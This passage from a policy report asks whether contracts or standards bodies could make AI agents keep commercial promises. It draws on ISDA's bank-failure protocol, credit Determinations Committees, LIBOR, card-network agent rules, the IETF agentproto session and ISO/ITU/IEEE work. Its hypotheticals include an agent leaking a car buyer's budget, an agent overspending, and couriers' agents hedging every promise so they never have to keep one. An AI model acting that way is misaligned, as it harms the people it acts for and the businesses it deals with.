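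AI developers could copy nearly all of this. A developer that accepted an annex on firm quotes but not one on confidentiality would still share a rule on quotes with every other developer that had accepted the quotes annex. The letter makes terms easy to accept, but it gives a developer no reason to accept terms that require it to give something up. In 2014 ISDA tried the same method on a promise that did require this of its signatories.

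### The promise not to run from a failing bank

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its trading partners drained it of cash in two ways. Many used their contractual right to terminate at once. Firms that owed Lehman money often kept their contracts but stopped paying, according to the Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important US Banking Organizations* (2017).

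Suppose a failing bank owes ten firms $10 million each. If all ten wait, the bank can sell its assets slowly and repay each firm $9 million. If all ten terminate their contracts at once, the bank has to sell in a hurry and each firm gets $6 million. A firm that terminates alone gets its full $10 million, while one that waits as the rest terminate gets $3 million. Each firm does better by terminating, whatever the others do, so they all terminate and each gets $3 million less than if all had waited. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2017), a staff member compares this to a theatre fire, in which it makes sense for any one person to run for the exit.

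Several countries had laws that made trading partners wait, but a foreign court might not apply them to a contract under its own law. In November 2013 regulators from Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the US asked ISDA to revise its agreements (BaFin, *Joint initiative on derivatives*, 2013). Eleven months later, ISDA (2014) announced that 18 large banks had agreed to sign the Resolution Stay Protocol. If authorities stepped in to wind up or rescue one of the banks, the others would accept the delay imposed by the law of that bank's home country, even on contracts under foreign law. In the US this delay is generally one business day, which gives the authorities time to move the contracts to a healthy firm. The protocol covered more than 90% of the 18 banks' outstanding derivatives.

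The banks came from the US, Europe and Japan, so a contract can bind companies across borders where a national law may not. None was from mainland China, but a Chinese AI developer could sign a similar letter. An arbitration clause would make the letter easier to enforce, because China and the US have both promised by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Signing was formally voluntary (ISDA, 2014), but regulators pressed banks to do it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called on all the most important global banks to sign by the end of 2015 and said its members had committed to support this with regulatory or supervisory action.

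Firms under less pressure were slower to join. JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding* reports that hedge funds, pension funds and other investors hesitated because they owed duties to their own clients and would be giving up a valuable right to leave. Each fund had the same incentive not to sign as it had not to wait, since it does best by keeping that right while everyone else gives theirs up.

The Federal Reserve (2017) largely closed this gap with a rule that required the biggest banks to put the delay into their contracts. Signing ISDA's protocol, or a similar one, counted as compliance. The rule applied directly only to the banks, but it covered their contracts with everybody else, so a pension fund that wanted to trade with them had to accept the delay too. The first deadline was 1 January 2019, more than five years after the regulators' letter. ISDA had drafted its protocol quickly, but public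 rules were needed to bring in the reluctant firms.

### Who decides that a promise has come due

A bank's collapse is usually obvious, but other events are open to dispute. In a credit default swap, which works somewhat like insurance on a debt, the seller pays the buyer if a company or government has a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. Before 2009 each buyer had to notify its own seller, and a seller that disagreed could hold up a chain of other deals. To solve this, ISDA created the Determinations Committees, one for each of five regions, which decide whether a credit event has occurred for everyone using the standard terms.

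The committee for the Americas has had 11 voting firms since April 2026, according to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026). Eight are dealers, mostly large banks, and three are investment firms. A ruling on a credit event needs 80% of the votes, which is nine if everyone votes, so the dealers need at least one investment firm to agree. If a vote falls short, a panel of three independent experts decides.

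*The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an outside review that ISDA commissioned, counted 142 questions put to the committees over five years. The committees answered about 57% of them within 30 days, far faster than most courts, though a few took months. The independent panel had decided only four cases since the system began.

The voters often hold the contracts whose payout they decide. Awrey compares them to referees who bet on their own matches. The NZ Herald quoted people at member firms who described conflicts on almost every vote and said the rules did not allow anyone to step aside. ISDA's *To the market's credit* replies that neither dealers nor investors can force a decision alone and that the committees publish their votes. That is a reasonable defence against one side taking over, but it doesn't help if dealers and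 investors profit from the same answer.

ISDA's review found broad agreement that the committees usually get the answer right, although many of the people consulted sat on them. It still judged conflicts of interest to be the system's greatest risk, and most of the regulators interviewed named them as their main concern. It suggested adding three independent members, enough to block a decision. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) reported that a separate body would now control the committees' rules, but independent members were still a proposal. *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026) would have the committees normally explain their decisions but publish dissenting views only if the voters agreed unanimously.

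A committee of AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest. If it ruled that a dealership must honour a price its agent misquoted, every developer on the committee would expect the same ruling against its own customers. Independent adjudicators therefore seem worth paying for from the start, because members who benefit from the existing rules have little reason to add adjudicators later.

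### How banks manipulated LIBOR

For decades many swaps used the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) as their variable interest rate. Each day a panel of large banks reported the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. A bankers' trade group ran the system, which dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest.

Throwing out extreme reports makes cheating harder but does not prevent it. Suppose eight banks honestly report 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.07%. Without the two highest and two lowest, the average is 3.035%. If the bank at 3.02% reports 3.10% instead, the system discards the false report but now counts the 3.06% report, so the average rises to 3.045%. On swaps covering $10 billion, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

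Regulators in several countries found that banks had widely manipulated LIBOR, in some cases to profit from their own derivatives. Awrey explains that customers kept using LIBOR because their trading partners did, so a firm that switched alone would have found it harder to trade. LIBOR's wide use therefore protected the banks that abused it. Public authorities eventually pushed the market on to other rates, and the last LIBOR panel stopped reporting in 2023.

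Awrey argues that the Determinations Committees are vulnerable to similar abuse because many of the same banks have similar incentives, though he does not accuse the committees of it. A reliability score for AI agents would also be vulnerable if it relied on developers' own reports of broken promises, especially once shops depended on it. Records from both sides of each deal would be harder to manipulate.

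### Card networks' rules for agents

Visa and Mastercard also govern their networks by contract. Visa's rules bind the financial institutions in its network, and shops accept further terms in their agreements with the banks that process their card payments. Rules can therefore cover millions of businesses without everybody signing the same contract.

The card networks' older rules distinguish payments that a customer makes from later ones that a merchant starts with the customer's permission. An agent that waits two weeks for a price to fall and then buys from an unfamiliar shop fits neither category well. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* found that by April 2026 Visa's main rulebook had provisions for agents, which require identity checks and a Visa-issued token in place of the card number. Mastercard's public rules did not yet mention agents, although the company had launched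 products for them. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* adds that Visa's rules call for defined payment instructions and for order confirmations that last 120 days.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent show a shop three signed items: proof that Visa has approved the agent, a link to a known customer, and a fingerprint of the payment details. If a customer authorises up to $40 for a water filter and the agent tries to spend $80, the system can reject the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also requires signed records of the customer's instructions and the shopping cart. These checks stop a breach before it happens, which is better than suing afterwards, but they cover only what the customer spelled out.

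If the customer set no limit and the agent bought the wrong filter at double the usual price, she might have no right under US payment rules to dispute the charge as unauthorised, because she gave the agent access to her account. TinyFish found no dispute category for agents in either network's public guides. Agents can also avoid the card networks by using x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets them pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Customers have no right to reverse those payments.

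### A contract for agents

A protocol for agents could combine ISDA's letter with the card networks' chain of contracts. The right-hand column below sketches this hypothetical agreement.

| | Resolution Stay Protocol | Possible agent protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Large banks, then other firms | Developers and businesses that run agents |
| **Triggering event** | Authorities step in at a failing bank | An agent sends "agree" under the shared definition |
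| **Promised conduct** | Wait before terminating contracts | Deliver on the agreed terms |
| **Evidence** | Official announcement | Logs from both agents and an independent delivery record |
| **Adjudicator** | Courts | Three people with no stake in the result, who rule within seven days |
| **Penalty** | Damages, plus pressure from supervisors | Payment from a deposit, then suspension |

Developers such as OpenAI don't deliver parcels, so they and the couriers would have to promise different things. A developer could promise that its agents send "agree" only when the business has authorised the deal, and that they keep an accurate log. It could also promise to include the courier's duties in its contracts with courier companies, much as banks pass card rules on to shops. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026)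 recommends standard agent IDs, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Developers could make agent IDs and incident reporting a condition of signing without waiting for a law.

The penalty is harder to design. If a courier saves $20 by breaking a promise and shops can prove one breach in four, only a penalty above $80 makes breaking promises unprofitable. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment that is unreasonably large compared with the loss. If a late box costs the shop $30, a court might not enforce an $80 penalty. Suspension could deter more, but rivals that jointly shut a company out risk breaking competition law.

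### Who and what the contract would miss

The car buyer doesn't sign the contract. The companies that do sign it write the terms, so they could give her a right to sue when an agent breaks the protocol, or they could leave her with the loss. Under its rules, Visa, for example, asks cardholders to acknowledge responsibility for their agents' purchases, according to TinyFish. ISDA's new governance procedure allows at least 30 days for comment on rule changes, which helps firms with lawyers but would do little for most car buyers. The developers' consent would be a strong justification for holding them to the contract, but a much weaker one for imposing its terms on their customers.

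Breaches would also be harder to detect than a bank failure, especially if an agent leaks private information such as the car buyer's budget. The Determinations Committees have struggled with a milder version of this problem because they may use only information that is public or that they can publish, so a credit event can go unproved. In July they received a mandate to draft rules for receiving more information (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026). Adjudicators for agents would need access to private logs from the start.

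Since the developer of an open-weight model can't take responsibility for altered copies, the business that runs a copy could sign the contract instead, and the protocol could issue credentials to that business whichever model it used. A business that refused to sign could still trade, but each signatory might decide to ask it for payment in advance.

The largest difference is that regulators pressed the banks to sign. They had power over all of the first 18 signatories, and they later made it hard for others to stay out. No regulator appears to have told AI developers to accept a similar contract. Large customers, card networks and insurers could apply some of that pressure. For instance, an insurer that pays shops for late deliveries could cover only deals made under the protocol. But it would have little reason to insist on rules against losses it doesn't cover, such as the higher price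 a car buyer pays after her assistant reveals her budget.

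## Could an open process like the IETF's do it?

A car buyer has no say in a contract between AI developers, but she could take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most core internet protocols, by signing up to a mailing list. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the IETF has no members, and governments have no formal role in it. People participate as individuals, although technology companies pay some of them to do so full time.

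In July 2026 a group of engineers asked the IETF to work on communication between AI agents. The idea was received warmly, but their plan, which deliberately left out how agents behave, was received poorly.

### From a draft to a standard

Suppose an engineer at a courier company wants a common format for price quotes that includes each quote's expiry time. She writes it up as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post. A draft is only work in progress and is valid for at most six months, according to a standard notice from the IETF (2026), so posting one doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

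If enough people are interested, a working group may adopt her draft, and the group then controls the text. Its chairs look for rough consensus, which they judge by whether the group has properly dealt with each objection, not by counting votes. At meetings they sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support. One person with a sound technical objection can hold up a popular draft, but the draft can go ahead once the group has considered and answered the objection.

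When the group finishes a draft, the group's area director reviews it, and everyone at the IETF gets at least two weeks to comment. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up mostly of the area directors, then decides whether to approve it. An approved draft becomes a "Proposed Standard" in the IETF's permanent document series. It can later become a full "Internet Standard" if at least two independent implementations work together and many people use them.

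An engineer who thinks the group ignored her can appeal to the chairs, then to the area director, the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers. OX Security had no comparable route when it disagreed with Anthropic about a flaw in MCP. MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life, whereas ten people drawn at random from experienced volunteers choose the IETF's leadership each year. A petition from 20 eligible IETF participants can also start a process to recall any leader.

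The IETF's unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code". Its engineers trust a protocol more once different people have built versions of it that work together. Such working versions helped TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol suite, beat a rival from the formal standards bodies. But nobody has to use an IETF standard, so our engineer could get her quote format through every stage and still find that no dealership's agent supports it.

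### The July 2026 meeting

The proposal for agents grew out of a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). The organisers wanted agents from different companies to work together, for instance when a diner's agent books a table through a restaurant service's agent. In January, Raggett (2026) quoted a draft plan in which A2A was the expected baseline for a new agent protocol. In March the IETF held a meeting to survey existing work, but it was not meant to form a group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

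By summer the plan had changed. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked for a meeting to form a working group called agentproto. The group's main product would be a session protocol that could run underneath MCP and A2A. Most of the nine proponents worked for Cisco, Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile or Alibaba, and none represented Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A session here is a lasting connection that keeps track of what a conversation is about. In the proponents' example, a traveller tells her agent to cancel the hotel for a business trip but keep the flight. The message has to reach the right agent through several companies' systems, perhaps interrupting a large file transfer on the way. Sarker (2026) argued that MCP and A2A lack both this continuity and a way to verify who delegated a task to whom along a chain of agents.

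The IETF discussed the plan in Vienna on 23 July at a "Birds of a Feather" session, or BoF, its name for an early discussion of a topic. The IETF listed 368 attendees. The chairs asked for eight shows of hands, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
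| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These shows of hands were not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list. The results look contradictory, since most people rejected the charter's scope and then supported forming a group based on that charter. One proponent suggested that some had voted against the scope because it was incomplete, not wrong. Judging by the discussion, it's more likely that people found the scope too broad or too vague, because several experienced participants asked for a smaller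 or differently framed one.

The last row is probably the most important for an organisation that relies on running code. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result. The 42 volunteers were about 11% of those attending, and raising a hand didn't commit anyone's employer. However, the chairs added this question during the session, and many people there may not have built agents at all.

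### Was the group chartered?

Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, incorrectly reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". A Birds of a Feather (BoF) session can recommend a working group, but only the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) can charter one, and it announces this publicly. For example, the IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced the formation of Web Bot Auth, which works on how automated visitors prove their identity to websites.

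The IETF's next meeting took place in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. No such announcement for agentproto appears to have followed, so it is safest to treat agentproto as a proposal. The agenda for another session at that meeting listed it as related work, which suggests that people were still considering the idea but doesn't show that it had a charter.

### Why would MCP and A2A users move?

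One participant in Vienna asked why the MCP and A2A communities would "re-plumb" onto an IETF layer when both protocols already handled sessions and context at scale. Another pointed out that A2A has an identifier for grouping messages that serve the same goal. A third noted that MCP was about to remove sessions from its specification. It did so five days later, so this was a poor time to offer MCP's developers a session protocol.

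The proponents had some reasonable answers. An engineer who builds these systems said that there were dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages, and that joining them required custom code. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, thought MCP's difficulties with sessions showed the need for a new protocol. Someone from MCP had also proposed a change to the draft charter, which the proponents took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

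These answers explain why a common layer might be useful, but they give a company with a working product little reason to rebuild it. The first developer to adopt the layer has to do that work immediately and benefits only when others adopt it too. Stephen Farrell, an IETF participant, wondered whether the world would take notice and suggested waiting until somebody else had shown that agents could safely pass authorisation information to each other.

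Ted Hardie had a better idea, which was to drop the session layer and write a protocol that carries context between companies, so that MCP and A2A developers wouldn't see it as a replacement for their protocols. Brian Trammell proposed defining what A2A's context identifier means. A small addition like that seems much more likely to succeed, because A2A's developers could adopt it without replacing anything.

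### The dispute over behaviour

The draft charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) excluded "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics". It also excluded "behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up. The group could still limit the damage from such errors, for instance by designing a message for asking the user to confirm a purchase.

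Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security altogether. Bisht accepted that the IETF couldn't solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as faked calls. Suresh Krishnan answered that another IETF group, which maintains the OAuth system for granting access, should handle rules about what an agent may do.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Bisht wanted better evidence of misconduct, which a message format can carry, and did not ask the IETF to define good conduct. The OAuth group can also help only in part, because a permission can stop the courier's agent from opening the shop's customer list but can't make the courier deliver on Friday.

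The business trip shows what the exclusion means in practice. In their slides, the proponents ask whether the traveller has already paid for the cancelled hotel and whether she is due a refund. An IETF protocol could ensure that the hotel's agent is told which booking she cancelled and when, but whether the hotel owes her money depends on its terms and on consumer law.

Even the evidence may be incomplete. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an audit is useful only if someone can still find out who was responsible for the agent after sessions end and login credentials expire. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a gap or assume that another group was covering it. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the plan would identify an agent's owner for legal liability. If nobody takes on this work, the shop could have a complete record of a broken promise but no way to find out who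 is responsible.

### Discovery, auditing and the W3C

Before the car buyer's assistant can ask for a quote, it has to find the dealerships' agents. A second proposal, Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN), would let it look them up across the internet, possibly through DNS, the directory that turns names, such as those of websites, into network addresses. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) presents DAWN's July session as a refusal. *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, is more positive. It reports enough support to continue, with a formal proposal expected in November. It isn't clear whether a group has formed since.

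The DAWN group also argued about scope. One participant thought it made little sense to leave trust out, because some of the agents people discover will be malicious. The responsible area director insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish something, according to the IETF's minutes. This is a sensible way to produce a directory, but the assistant would still have to work out which of the listed dealerships are honest.

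A third proposal, Dynamic Multi-Agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC), dealt with how groups of agents could work together securely. It also had a session in Vienna, but the session was not meant to form a working group, so DMSC was at an earlier stage than the other two.

The proposal closest to enforcing promises came in November, when the IETF scheduled a session called AUDIT. Its agenda distinguished logging from auditing and included cases about consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and records of audio and text conversations. A shared audit format could help the shop and the courier compare their records in a dispute. The session was meant to discuss scope and a possible charter, so any standard is some way off.

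The Internet Architecture Board also planned a workshop in Prague for October 2026, which the IETF said would cover authentication that can withstand quantum computers. Such authentication could eventually matter for signed Agent Cards, but it doesn't affect whether agents keep their promises.

The W3C also has a community group on agent protocols. Anyone can join such groups, but their publications are not W3C standards. In late 2025 the group's members discussed how organisations could vouch for the identity of one another's agents (Chang, 2025) and, according to a later message from Chang, how two agents could each prove who they are before a transaction. This work would help the shop know that it is dealing with the real courier.

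### How rivalry slows consensus

The agentproto proponents took eight months to get from a side meeting to a BoF, and a year after the side meeting there was still no sign of a working group. A2A reached a stable first version in less than a year. Part of the delay comes from the IETF holding only three main meetings a year. *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, identifies another cause.

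Simcoe studied the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet turned from an academic network into a commercial one and standards began to take much longer to complete. Commercial rivalry might explain the slowdown, but so might harder technical problems. To separate the two, he compared standards with informational and experimental documents, which go through a similar process but give firms less reason to fight because they don't commit the industry to one design. He also used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was.

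Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards than for the other documents. Simcoe concluded that conflicts over who would gain from a standard explained much of the slowdown. His comparison makes it unlikely that a general growth in complexity explains the whole effect, but it can't fully rule out that companies were more likely to join the groups whose standards were hardest to write.

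The finding suggests that the IETF would struggle to define "agree". Two firms that each prefer their own standard, as in the choice between A and B, have a reason to keep arguing, and rough consensus gives a determined minority many chances to do so. The delays would probably be worse than those Simcoe found, because a rule on who pays for late deliveries could be worth millions to a firm, while a date format is worth little.

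### Could the IETF specify a commitment?

The IETF has successfully set a rule of conduct before. An overloaded network drops some of the data passing through it, and the IETF's standard for TCP requires senders that notice the loss to slow down. A sender that ignored the rule could take capacity from everyone else, much like a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most computers follow the rule anyway because it is built into their operating systems and few people want to change it.

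This precedent supports rules that are short, easy to test and suitable as a default. An IETF standard could require every quote to carry an expiry time and forbid agents from rejecting an acceptance as late if it arrives before then. It could also define a standard form of Singh's four-part commitment for agents from any developer. Engineers could test most of this with a fixed list of cases.

The approach would be much harder to extend to bargaining in good faith or keeping a budget secret. TCP's rule is a small algorithm, whereas an agent's conduct depends on its training, its instructions and what its principal stands to gain. A courier that profits from breaking promises also has a much stronger reason to change the default than someone watching a film does.

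The IETF's AI Preferences group is developing a standard way for publishers to state whether AI companies may train on their work. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that the group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. The IETF could treat agents' commitments the same way, by defining how to write them down and leaving the consequences of breaking them to contracts, courts and regulators.

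### The IETF on the five tests

The IETF has a better claim to legitimacy than the developers' own groups because anyone can object, the arguments are public, and an outsider can appeal. But its participants are mostly network engineers, who are well qualified to decide how agents should send each other a hotel cancellation and have no special authority to decide whether the hotel must give a refund.

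The IETF is slow. Its main advantage is that a long review can catch mistakes before millions of people depend on them. Mistakes in MCP's first login method were caught too late. One participant in Vienna reasonably asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework for such a fast-moving technology.

The IETF is harder for a company to capture than the Agentic AI Foundation because no company can buy a vote or a veto. A rich company could still do it by paying more people to write drafts and attend meetings. Bucknall and colleagues cite research in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts in the 2010s. They also report complaints that confrontational habits keep non-profit groups away.

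The IETF works well across geopolitical divides. Engineers from Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba presented the agentproto plan with engineers from Cisco and Nokia, and they didn't need any government's approval to work together. On agent standards, though, they have so far cooperated only on a proposal. American and Chinese products that use the same finished standard would be better evidence of the IETF's reach.

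The IETF has almost no power to make anyone comply with its standards, so its security standards can take many years to be widely adopted. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the IETF published a standard for encrypting web traffic in 2000, yet half of the most popular websites still didn't use encryption by default in 2017. DNSSEC, which protects internet names against forgery, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption. In both cases the technology worked, but many website operators had little to gain from paying for it.

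Web encryption eventually spread because a free service made it easy, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal ones. An IETF standard for agents' commitments would need similar help. OpenAI or Google could turn it on by default, large customers could refuse to buy agents without it, or a regulator could require it.

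## Could ISO, IEC, IEEE or the ITU do it?

A government that wants agents to follow a standard can most easily cite one from a formal standards body. ISO covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology. They share an AI committee, SC 42. IEEE, the engineers' association that took in FIPA, also publishes standards. So does the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

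In August 2026 the ITU approved a standard on how agents should work together. But none of the four bodies appears to be writing rules on whether agents keep their promises.

### Who votes

In ISO and IEC, one organisation casts each country's vote. ANSI, a private non-profit, votes on behalf of the United States, and a government agency votes on behalf of China. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee that oversees SC 42, listed 25 voting members for its May meeting, including the US, China and Russia. Luxembourg's vote counts as much as theirs. Companies have no vote, but their employees write many of the drafts and sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes.

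In some IEEE projects individuals vote, and in others each company or other organisation has one vote. A draft passes if at least 75% of the voting group return a ballot and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no approve.

The ITU has 194 member states. Companies can join as "sector members", propose texts and comment on drafts. For most technical standards, members get four weeks to object once a group of experts has accepted a draft. If a dispute returns to that group, the draft can still pass unless two or more of the states present oppose it.

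### From proposal to publication at ISO

Suppose Britain's national body asks ISO to define what an agent means by "agree". The proposal would go through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | Several months to a year or more |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
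| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | A few weeks |

At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting members. If all of them voted yes or no and no other country voted, 13 no votes could block the British draft. ISO can skip the approval vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

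ISO (2026) puts new projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, most of them on the longest. Projects also slip. A standard on how AI systems nudge people was moved from the 18-month track to the 36-month one (Filip, 2024, *Opening Plenary Report*). SC 42 was already drafting new vocabulary for generative AI in October 2024, and ISO still listed it as under development in June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

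Specifications written elsewhere can become standards faster. A voting country or an approved partner can submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, as the industry group Ecma did with Microsoft's disputed OOXML document format. ISO and IEC's joint committee also accepts "publicly available specifications" from organisations it has vetted. The Linux Foundation used this route for SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. The foundation could probably do the same for MCP and A2A.

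### The agent projects

SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, but agents appeared only among its ideas for later work. No title on ISO's June 2026 list mentions agents. Some of the work is still relevant, such as a standard on AI system logging that had reached its final vote. It could help a shop prove what a courier's agent promised.

IEEE has authorised at least ten agent projects since 2023. Some, such as IEEE's *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems* (2026), cover a single field. IEEE (2023) describes the oldest as supporting interactions between many applications and agents. Its working group was still active 18 months later and seemed to be developing a reference implementation, a working version for others to copy (Padget, 2025).

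The table lists the main projects.

| Body | Project | Subject | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 26983 | Governing the trustworthiness of agents | Vote on proposal opened 7 August 2026 |
| IEEE | P3394 | Interface for language-model agents | Authorised 21 September 2023 |
| IEEE | P3709 | Technical framework for agentic AI | Authorised 10 September 2025 |
| IEEE | P3777 | Benchmarks for agents | Authorised 10 December 2025 |
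| IEEE | P3945 | Industrial agents, with a part on links between agents | Authorised 12 February 2026 |
| IEEE | P3931 | Agent descriptions and registries | Authorised 26 March 2026 |
| IEEE | P3971 | Interoperability of scientific agents | Authorised 26 March 2026 |
| ITU | F.748.93 | Framework and requirements for agent interoperability | Approved 29 August 2026 |
| ITU | TR.ltf-AAI | Landscape of trust frameworks for agentic AI | New in December 2025 |
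| ITU | QSTR.ACC | Signalling and protocols for collaborating agents | New in March 2026 |
| ITU | YSTR.NAC | Networks for collaborating agents | Under study in December 2025, due November 2026 |
| ITU | Y.Terms-AIAN | Vocabulary for agents in networks | Under study, due in the third quarter of 2027 |

These projects mostly concern architecture, vocabulary, interfaces and measurement. The registry project would test for misleading agent descriptions, but IEEE (2026) puts trust scores and governance policies outside its scope. The benchmarks in P3777 may include "ethical compliance", which is closer to conduct, but benchmarks don't require agents to behave in a particular way. ISO's proposal on trustworthiness may go further, but it comes from the blockchain committee and was only at its first vote.

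The ITU comes closest to addressing agents' conduct with a new focus group on trust and identity. The idea behind it is that an actor's trustworthiness "tells us how that actor can be expected to behave", as quoted in Developing Telecoms' *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable*. The group plans benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, which could help a shop spot a courier whose agent often breaks promises. It scheduled its first two meetings for November 2026 and January 2027, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*. Any standards would come later, through the ITU's security experts.

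ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard that companies can already be audited against, covers how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor could certify that the courier company assesses risks and keeps good records even if its agent promises every customer delivery on Friday and the company delivers on Monday.

### What formal status buys

Standards from all four bodies are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Formal approval makes them easier to require, because a purchasing department or legislature can cite a stable text that it didn't have to write.

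International standards also matter in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation pursues an accepted aim such as safety and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, the EU lost a case because it had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard let Peru sell its fish as "Peruvian sardines". Similarly, a country with its own rule for agents' quotes might have to explain why it had not followed an ISO standard.

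The agreement doesn't name the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of it adopted six principles for developing international standards:

- transparency, so that outsiders see drafts in time to comment
- openness to the relevant bodies of all WTO members
- impartiality and consensus, without favouring particular suppliers or countries
- effectiveness and relevance to real regulatory and market needs
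- coherence, which means avoiding conflict with other international standards
- a development dimension, which means helping poorer countries take part

In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a "dolphin-safe" tuna definition was not an international standard. The body behind it failed the openness principle because countries could join only by invitation. The lead maintainers' vetoes would probably count against MCP under the impartiality principle. The IETF has a much better claim to be an international standards body. The US has long argued that any body following the principles should qualify, whereas EU law on standardisation names only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international bodies.

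This advantage is smaller for agents than for tinned fish because the agreement covers goods, and companies mostly sell agents as online services, for which WTO rules on standards are weaker. The WTO's appeal judges lost their quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses any case can stall by appealing.

### How OSI lost to TCP/IP

In the 1980s ISO and the ITU's predecessor designed a set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Bucknall and colleagues write that the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC endorsed it. From 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network products.

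The OSI committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had built working versions. They also had to reconcile many competing interests, which made the specifications so complex that different companies' products had trouble working together. Meanwhile, TCP/IP's designers revised it while people were using it. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their work by email over TCP/IP. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

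Besides being specified too early, OSI faced a rival, TCP/IP, that had a head start in universities and became nearly impossible to displace as the web grew after 1993. TCP/IP had also been mandated. On 1 January 1983 the managers of ARPANET, the American defence network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled the network's old protocol, so every connected computer had to use TCP/IP. Government pressure probably worked for TCP/IP but not for OSI because ARPANET's managers required software that already ran, while federal buyers had to ask for products that were scarce and untested.

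The ITU may be repeating the mistake with agents. Its *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) justifies F.748.93 partly by the absence of standard frameworks, although A2A had been available for seven months. In July 2026 a member proposed a survey of existing agent protocols, which would have been more useful before the ITU wrote its requirements. The ITU also acknowledges that its agent projects use inconsistent terms, and it doesn't expect to finish the vocabulary meant to fix this until 2027.

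Writing the standard early would be even riskier for rules of conduct. A committee can define "agree" carefully and learn only after release that couriers' agents attach a condition to every promise so that they never have to keep one.

### Formal standards that succeeded

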